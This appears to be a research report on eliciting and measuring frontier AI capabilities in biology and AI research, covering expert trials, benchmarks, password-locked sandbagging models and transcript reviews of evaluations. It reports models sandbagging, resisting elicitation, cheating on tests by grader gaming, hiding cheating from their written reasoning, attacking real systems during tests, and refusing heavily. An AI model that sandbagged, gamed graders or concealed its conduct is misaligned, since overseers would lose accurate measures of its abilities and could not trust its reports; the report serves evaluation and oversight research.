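SecureBio tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026, before its release, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. On four sets of questions with known answers, the model did better than essentially all the experts who had taken them. It scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

The results were less conclusive when the model worked as an agent. It beat the median expert on a set of three computer-based tasks. On a second set, which required it to use specialised biological AI tools, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. The refusals were also hard to score, because the model sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative, and then gave an answer that met many of the criteria for the original task. Counting every refusal as a failure would understate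 what a user could get from the model, while leaving refusals out would base the score on a small and possibly unrepresentative set of attempts.

Three of SecureBio's scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours talking to the model. Its reasoning impressed them, and in one case it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. They also caught it misreading a paper and repeating the error until corrected. It refused so many questions in two of the scientists' fields that they could not find the limits of its knowledge there. They found that rewording a request could weaken a refusal, but did not make a concerted attempt to break the safeguards.

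For this model, then, refusals limited the experts as well as the automated tests. Hiring better biologists would have helped less than getting a version trained not to refuse. Anthropic found, though, that even its version without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

### Why the gap is harder to close than in cybersecurity

An agent attacking a computer can quickly check whether an exploit works. In biology, the equivalent check is often an experiment that takes days or weeks, and nobody can responsibly run one to test a weapon, so test designers have to score something else. For example, one of Anthropic's automated tests checks computer-generated DNA designs against a list of criteria. Anthropic plans to retire it because the scoring can reject a valid approach and pass a design that would not function. If an automated testing agent tuned a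 model on this test, the model would learn to satisfy the criteria, so a higher score would be poor evidence of greater biological ability.

Laboratory work also depends on tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising and seldom write down. This adds to agents' existing disadvantage with unwritten knowledge, and an agent can't see that a culture looks unhealthy unless someone sends it a picture. But in the Active Site trial, 55% of the novices without models managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard because it takes tacit skill. Such skill is still an obstacle, though experts may have exaggerated how much it protects against a determined beginner with eight weeks and a well-stocked laboratory.

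Other knowledge is missing because people restrict it. Specialists in dangerous pathogens don't publish everything they know, and developers stop their models from answering many questions on the subject. These restrictions can affect the automated testing agent as well as the model under test. An agent built on a public model may refuse to write the test questions or write weak ones. Anthropic offers the version of its best model with looser biology safeguards only to organisations it has approved. An inspectorate would need similar access for its testing agent, even if the developer had given it an unrestricted copy of the model under test.

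Many of the existing benchmarks have also become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report, found that many tasks no longer provide information about the latest models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version:

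P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 and better elicitation raises a model's effective ability by 1 unit. If the question is easy for the model, with θ 4 units above b, P rises from 98.2% to 99.3%. If the question's difficulty matches the model's ability, P rises from 50% to 73%.

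The same improvement in elicitation therefore barely raises scores on easy questions. If an inspectorate compared agents with experts on a saturated benchmark, it would find almost no gap, even if the experts were much better at elicitation. It should choose questions that the model gets right about half the time, and replace them as models improve.

Small differences on the remaining benchmarks are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to let newer models use their reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. This reversed the order of the two models, so a gap of three or four points between an agent and an expert on this test would mean little.

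### Agents and automated laboratories

Some of these obstacles are shrinking. Much of modern biology is done on computers, and parts of it have answers that a computer can check. In the RNA test, for example, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics scored the models' predictions against its unpublished data. Mythos 5.1 matched the best human participants with very little prompting and nobody steering it.

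In a variant of the test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 reports and scores from eight earlier attempts by another model and told it to improve on them. An automated testing agent would do much the same thing. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, but it also had twice as many tokens and 24 hours of tool use instead of two. The test therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the reports and how much came from the extra tokens and time.

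Laboratory robots could make manual skill less important. One of the three tasks on which GPT-5.5 beat the median expert was writing code to control such a robot. If agents can order experiments and read the results, they will get a kind of feedback they now lack, although each round will still take far longer than running a program. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not apply once tools like these are in use. Their trial also used models from 2025, which are now several generations old.

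Anthropic states in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

Robots and larger budgets help less with the weaknesses that the red teams keep reporting. An experiment can show that one step works, but not that the overall strategy is sensible or the idea is new. Anthropic found that better prompts and scaffolds partly corrected Mythos 5.1's errors, but that the model still lacked new ideas.

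An inspectorate could already measure the elicitation gap on biology tasks that computers can score, by running the three-group experiment described earlier with unpublished data on harmless subjects. For complete research plans, it would still need several specialists to rate each plan without knowing whether an expert or an agent had produced it.

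## Benchmarks, staff surveys and internal records of AI research ability

As in cybersecurity, a computer can check much of the work in AI research, for example by timing a program or measuring how accurate a newly trained model is. But as in biology, it can't check whether a research question was worth asking or whether an overall plan is sound. Evaluators started with the parts that computers can score. Now that models have mastered many of those tasks, developers increasingly rely on surveys of their own staff and records of what agents do at work.

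### Tests with human baselines

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as repairing a damaged model or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger one. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts as a human baseline. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high.

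Five of these problems now belong to the larger set of tasks that METR uses to estimate time horizons. As METR explained in March 2026, the set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. METR times skilled people doing each task where it can, and otherwise a researcher estimates its length. A model typically attempts each task eight times, each attempt passes or fails, and METR fits a curve to the results:

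p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply p falls as t increases. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon was just over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

Small changes in method change the 12-hour estimate a lot. When METR used only unpublished tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done so well on the RE-Bench problems, which are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell to 9 hours, although this change would be expected to favor the model. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

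The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length. By January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The resulting margins of error are wide. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The gain from better elicitation would have to be very large to show up clearly in one such estimate.

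More long tasks would narrow the interval, but METR has spent several researcher-years collecting a still incomplete set of human completion times. METR's present tasks are also self-contained, which very long tasks are less likely to be. METR timed skilled professionals, but it expects that top engineers, such as those at AI developers, would have been faster.

Models are approaching the maximum score on the existing tasks. On the four RE-Bench problems that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered, Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86% to 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

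### Does scaffold expertise matter less now?

In 2024 METR tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. A small amount of work on the scaffold improved the model's results substantially. METR found that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but couldn't confidently set an upper limit on its capabilities. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

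METR later got a very different result when it tried Claude Code and Codex in place of its own scaffold. It found no significant difference in scores, including for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

These findings are compatible. In 2024 METR was adapting its scaffold to a new kind of model, whereas the later test compared scaffolds that engineers had already developed for similar models. Developers have also trained newer models to use tools over many steps, so a plain scaffold probably elicits more of their ability. METR could also have missed a fairly large difference, given intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, although comparisons on the same tasks are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates.

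Scaffold expertise has probably lost value for routine tests on self-contained software tasks. It still matters for long and loosely defined work, as GPT-5's range of scores on the university network showed. It will matter again whenever a developer produces a model that works in a new way. Outside testers may then have little time to learn how to use it. SecureBio, for example, had only eight days with GPT-5.5.

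### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines this survey closely, drawing on documents that Anthropic did not publish.

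The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen such answers could have meant a chance of 1% or of 49%.

Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result, but it had no reason to believe Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. The questionnaire's wording also encouraged low answers. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

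The survey had a more basic weakness as evidence about elicitation, because it asked people to predict the effect of improvements that nobody had made. METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge the upper limits of models they had spent little time with. Its own 2025 trial gave it grounds for doubt, since experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Anthropic could have tested the prediction directly by giving a few engineers several weeks to improve the scaffold and measuring how much more the model could do.

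METR also objected to the threshold itself, because agents that ran every experiment while people chose the direction would fall short of full automation but could still greatly speed up AI progress.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this mostly on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. Evidence from public use isn't available to a developer deciding whether to release a model. METR's independence was also limited, since Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though Anthropic removed nothing.

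### From ability to speed

By the next Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated too. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction. Much now depended on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

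In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. That view would have been hard to reach from the public report alone.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic by then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's staffing, training compute, employee surveys and results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80%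 of the acceleration to AI assistance.

This is better evidence than the survey of 16, but it concerns the pace of a company's research, which depends on its people, computing and management as well as its models. It therefore can't show how much one model could do with better elicitation. It is also a late signal, because agents must have been changing the work for some time before the pace rises measurably. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

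### Records of agents at work

OpenAI has published more about individual tasks, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's November figures. In October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of the assignments that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

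Internal records cover difficulties that test designers usually remove. The time horizon curve based on METR's figures for Opus 4.6 implies about a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents, presumably using stronger models, had a 46% success rate on tasks of roughly that length. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the methods of estimating human time differ. Still, one would expect a lower success rate when the work depends on a large private codebase, colleagues' unwritten knowledge and incomplete instructions.

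The records also give some idea of how much human help adds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. These were experts working with agents, but the figure doesn't measure an elicitation gap, because nobody reran the tasks without help and the researchers were trying to finish their work rather than find the limit of the model's ability.

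The researchers also used far more computing than most tests allow. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An outside tester with a budget of a few dollars per task would not be measuring what agents can do at that level of spending.

Interviews covered research judgement, which the success rates do not measure directly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff still criticised agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. A benchmark with fixed questions would probably not detect that change.

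### How the choice of tasks affects the success rate

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. This could account for much of the improvement. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and researchers assign only these two kinds. If monitoring makes up 10% of the assignments, the overall rate is:

0.10 × 79% + 0.90 × 25% ≈ 30%

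If monitoring grows to 40% of the assignments, the rate becomes:

0.40 × 79% + 0.60 × 25% ≈ 47%

The overall rate has risen by about 16 points even though the agents have not improved. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which could lower the rate. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing monthly success rates for each type of task.

Grading is another weakness. In September OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. For example, if 100 tasks had 32 successes, 38 failures and 30 uncertain outcomes, the published rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the later rates may be less affected.

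The companies' figures also don't yet show whose agents are better, because they measure different things. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The company weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% measures success without intervention on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

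| Evidence | Amount of data | Main source of bias | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 problems, 71 human attempts | Clear goals and automatic scoring suit agents | Yes, but strong models now leave little to measure |
| METR's time horizons | About 230 tasks, few of them long | Self-contained tasks, and estimated times for most long ones | Only in part, because most tasks are private |
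| Anthropic's staff survey | 16 people | Wording and follow-ups that favoured low answers | Only with access to staff who had used the model |
| METR's study of Anthropic | One company, about 15 interviews | No controlled comparison | Only with similar access |
| OpenAI's task records | Work across a whole research organisation | Researchers choose the tasks and an AI system grades them | Not without the records |

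An inspectorate with access to such records could check them without repeating the work. Inspectors could draw 200 completed assignments at random and judge for themselves whether each had succeeded. If the true success rate were 46%, the rate in the sample would usually be within about 7 percentage points of it. They could also have the developer's agents attempt some tasks that researchers had kept for themselves, which would show how much the choice of tasks had raised the published rate.

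## Tests on models trained to hide what they can do

Researchers can train a model to hide an ability they have already measured, then score elicitation methods by how much of it they recover. This shows how far a score falls short of the model's true ability, which benchmarks, uplift trials and work records can't show. Because the model performs below its ability, as a sandbagging model would, these experiments also give some idea of how well each method works against sandbagging.

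### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the usual technique. In 2025 *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, used it to compare elicitation methods. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password, and badly when it doesn't.
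2. Measure the model's score with and without the password. The difference is the hidden ability.
3. Withhold the password and apply an elicitation method.
4. Measure the score again, still without the password.

The result is the share of the hidden ability that the method recovered. The calculation is the same as for the "performance gap recovered" in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, except that the locked score replaces the weak model's score and the score with the password is the ceiling.

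If a model scores 25% without its password and 75% with it, a method that raises the first score to 65% has recovered 80% of the hidden ability. The share recovered can slightly exceed 100% if the method also improves the model.

Hofstätter and colleagues tried prompting, including prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. They also tried fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs. Prompting and fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed, as Le, Tan and Williams-King note in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Only fine-tuning worked on code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning, though they also built a second kind of lock that was harder to undo.

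### Re-tests in 2026

Le and colleagues locked eleven models and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden ability, depending on the model, and steering recovered 94% to 101%. The steering result differed from the 2025 study's because that study pushed the model's internal values in a chosen direction, whereas Le and colleagues set them to the level seen when the model answers honestly. In the model they examined most closely, the lock released abruptly about 60% of the way to that level, so a smaller push did nothing. On code, their method recovered 92% to 105% for three models specialised in programming, but only 39% for a general model.

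However, they mostly measured the honest level by running the model with its password, which a real tester wouldn't have. In a version that never used the password, recovery of hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. Steering therefore isn't yet a substitute for fine-tuning, which needs correct answers but no password.

Neither method recovered most of the hidden ability under the harder lock. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% on the version Le and colleagues built. Steering seemed to recover 89% on the version Hofstätter and colleagues had released when the researchers looked only at which answer the model favoured. But much of the text the model wrote was incoherent, and steering recovered only 35% of the ability in usable form. A tester who scores single-letter answers can therefore overestimate what a method has recovered.

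In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the released locked models and four others that they had simply told to underperform. The table gives accuracy, not the share recovered. The fine-tuning figures are averages of five trials using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

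| Model | Prefilling | Five solved examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, told to underperform | 31% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | 68% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to underperform | 42% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, told to underperform | 28% | 20% | 74% |
| Mistral base model, password lock | 57% | 58% | 39% |
| Mistral instruct model, password lock | 50% | 51% | 21% |
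| Mistral base model, harder lock | 61% | 27% | 55% |
| Mistral instruct model, harder lock | 25% | 28% | 34% |

No method was always best, and choosing the wrong one could lower the result by more than 40 points. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five trials on Qwen3-32B.

Fine-tuning did much worse on the password-locked models in Niyigaba and colleagues' tests than in Le and colleagues' tests. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues used training examples from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the released models hide hazardous knowledge.

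### Why fine-tuning should remove sandbagging

Redwood Research has set out the argument for fine-tuning as a remedy. It has three premises:

1. A model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Training penalises underperformance, because worse answers bring a larger error or a lower reward.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises, and the improvement carries over to the test.

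The first premise is doubtful when the tester has few tasks. Suppose a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing, and the model underperforms on only one of them. If that task is in the test half, the model is never trained on a task where it underperforms. Testers may also deliberately choose training tasks that differ from the test tasks, so that training reveals an existing skill instead of teaching a new one. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, but training on a subject outside the lock did little.

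The second premise fails if people can't demonstrate, or even recognise, the model's best work. Agents on RE-Bench checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training an agent to work like a person could make it worse. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from a weaker model left performance well below the true level, however many they used. People can partly compensate with effort, since they can spend a week preparing an example of something an agent does in five minutes. But *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* points out that future models may also reason in ways that are hard to imitate. Even a correct answer might not then be a usable demonstration.

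The main support for the third premise is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a model should need few examples to learn it. This is largely consistent with the evidence. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden ability with a single demonstration. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. A tester with only a handful of demonstrations may therefore recover too little on some tasks. Rare underperformance is another problem, because it hardly affects the training error but could hide the one success that makes a model dangerous.

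Reinforcement learning rewards good attempts, so it needs no demonstrations, but it can only reward what the model tries. In Greenblatt and colleagues' work, it recovered most coding ability but did badly on mathematics when the locked model's first attempts were very poor. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models could be trained to resist this kind of elicitation on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Redwood Research suggests that a person could propose a promising approach and check that the model follows it, which would be a good use of an expert's time.

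### AISI's auditing game

In these experiments, the testers knew which models were hiding something, but in a 2025 game run by AISI and its partners, testers had to find out for themselves. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests while others were honest. A second team of three or four people had up to 240 working hours to tell them apart. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second team could not do so reliably.

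Training gave the most promising results. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This would matter a great deal if one party wanted to accuse another of rigging a test, but it matters less to an inspectorate that only wants to know whether a model exceeds a capability limit, because the higher score is the relevant one in either case.

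AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that good demonstrations may be impossible to produce for messy, open-ended work, and that outside testers don't always have the access needed to train a model. The testers in the game also took their demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than those they were examining. An inspectorate testing the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to take demonstrations from.

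### Do locked models resemble real underperformance?

A password lock is a simple rule added on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real hidden ability might depend on context in more complicated ways, and that a model might show it less readily during training. They also found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues think real sandbagging might be harder to remove if the model adapts to the tester's efforts, but easier to notice if the model has to reason about it in writing.

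Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, a somewhat more realistic setup than one that relies on a password. Steering recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden ability when the model had to choose an answer, but failed in three of four trials when it had to write freely. They also found that the internal pattern of underperformance depended on how they had produced it. Steering fitted to models told to underperform recovered about 0% of the hidden ability in models trained to do so.

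Results from only one kind of test model can be misleading. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2025) restored the full performance of Mistral Large by adding noise to its weights, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to. On Le and colleagues' eleven locked models, noise recovered at most 3%. A method that works on several kinds of lock is more likely to work on real sandbagging, but nobody has yet shown that any such method does. Researchers also can't test a method this way for an ability they have never managed to observe.

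A more basic difference is that most of the missed capability in cybersecurity and AI research came from poor scaffolds or small token budgets, not from anything the model was hiding. Unlocking a password-locked model doesn't test a tester's skill at fixing those problems.

### Access and expertise

None of these studies compares automated testing agents with experts, since researchers applied all the methods themselves. They suggest that permission to fine-tune a model may matter more than who does the testing. On Llama-3.3-70B, an agent following a standard fine-tuning recipe would have beaten a person limited to the two prompting methods by about 46 points. A skilled person might have written better prompts, and on Qwen3-32B the simple prompts beat fine-tuning. The safest approach is to try every method several times and keep the best result, which is repetitive work that agents can do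 cheaply. *PostTrainBench* has shown that agents can fine-tune models without help.

Experts would then contribute mainly by writing correct demonstrations and suggesting approaches the model hasn't tried. If one good example is enough, this might take a specialist a few hours per test. It would take longer in biology, where answers are harder to check.

Some evidence also suggests that people and agents can audit models well together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. However, the three sabotaging models had not learned to conceal their behaviour, and the exercise did not involve hidden abilities.

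An inspectorate could use locked models to qualify its testers. It would give an automated testing agent and a group of experts the same models, access and budget, but not the passwords. Because the inspectorate would know the locked ability, it could measure how much each side missed as well as the gap between them. It would need several kinds of lock, including some new to both sides, and a few unlocked models to measure how much of the improvement came from training alone.

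## Case reports of automated tests that misled or misbehaved

Researchers train locked models to underperform, but ordinary test results can be wrong for simpler reasons. A broken tool or a refusal can make a score too low, and cheating can make it too high. Testers have found many such errors by reading transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during each attempt. Some transcripts also showed agents attacking people and systems outside the test.

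### What pass rates hid in 6,390 attempts

In 2025 AISI published a case study in which it had tested nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. The pass rates looked normal, rising steadily with release date, and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

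AISI's researchers examined the transcripts in three ways:

1. They read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that suggested a bug or poor elicitation.
2. They used software to measure every transcript's length, its mix of messages and the tools the model had called.
3. They searched for telltale phrases, and had another language model label individual messages in a smaller sample, for example as refusals or requests for help.

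The most serious problem was with a model that AISI calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were refusals. B4 typically entered the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted refusals as failures to solve the tasks, so it may have greatly understated what B4 could do, as with GPT-5.5's refusals in SecureBio's biology tests.

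Three other models gave up more gradually. After some work, they declared the task impossible, asked for help or gave the user instructions, and called fewer tools. One developer's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to high. AISI did not fix these faults and repeat the test, so the study shows that pass rates can hide poor elicitation, but it does not measure how much capability the test missed.

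Noticing B4's refusals did not require any knowledge of hacking. A specialist who read a few of the failures would have seen them, and so would an automated testing agent that counted messages. The error would have gone unnoticed only if nobody had looked beyond the score.

### Cheating

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described two types of cheating by AI models they had found in the centre's own test records. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In grader gaming, it passes the automated scoring without doing the task, for instance by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

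Successful cheating was rare on two well-known benchmarks, at 0.3% of logs on Cybench and 0.1% to 0.2% for each type on SWE-bench Verified. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, it reached 4.8%. All of these are lower bounds. Hamin and Edelman recommend three checks:

- Review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools to cover more of them than people can read.
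- Close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt.
- Agree for each benchmark on what agents may and may not use, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.

By July 2026 AISI had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to reach the goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not it works. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

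| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to rank the three OpenAI models reliably. AISI's rates cannot be compared with CAISI's because AISI counted attempts to cheat and CAISI counted successes. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for every capability result they publish, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results. They found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and they think how developers train a model matters a lot.

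Asking the models about their cheating is not a reliable check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning is also unreliable. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases.

Even when testers detect cheating, they have to decide how to score it. In June 2026 METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. R&D World gives the three time horizons that METR calculated:

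| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Closing the shortcut and rerunning the task is better, but an evaluator with only a few days before a model's release may not have time.

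### How much of the reading AI can do

CAISI had far too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes having language models review them with a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. The list also has an "other" category for tricks that nobody had anticipated.

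*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared such AI scanners with human reviewers on four kinds of flaw. The table shows how many of the human-confirmed flaws each scanner found. The last column is calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Flaw in the test | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4's flags that were correct |
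|---|---|---|---|
| The model could guess the answer | 93% | 44% | About 61% |
| The model could see the answer | 70% | 42% | About 39% |
| A tool failed | 74% | 17% | About 17% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | About 38% |

The scanners did worst on tool failures, which are a common cause of scores that are too low. Commands routinely fail in this kind of work, and the scanners often can't distinguish failures that are part of the task from real faults. CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, deliberately leaves out some software packages, but the scanners flagged the missing packages as faults. People therefore still have to check what the scanners flag.

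The scanners also found flaws that people reviewing a random sample would probably have missed. Some CORE-Bench tasks required the model to run a long analysis and report the labels on the resulting graph, but the labels were already written in the plotting code. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded these transcripts, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

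A scanner that misses many flaws can still be useful if it reads enough transcripts. If a fraction r of transcripts contain a flaw and the scanner finds a fraction s of them, the chance that it finds none in n transcripts is roughly:

(1 − r × s)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues recommend about 120 transcripts to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more with a scanner that finds half the flaws. At a 5% flaw rate, the chance of missing every flaw in that sample is just under 5%. A scanner that finds only 17% of flaws would need about 350 transcripts for the same confidence.

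This kind of scanning is affordable. In its 2025 case study, AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 per type of statement, but the actual cost would probably have been lower because many transcripts were shorter.

A single automated search can miss incidents, as Anthropic found. After some of its models attacked real systems during tests, the company searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the AI agent doing the search had left out some transcripts, and a fourth incident was discovered only in August, while Anthropic was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, using a simple filter. Anthropic reports that Claude reviewed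 the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found all four incidents again, but no others as serious.

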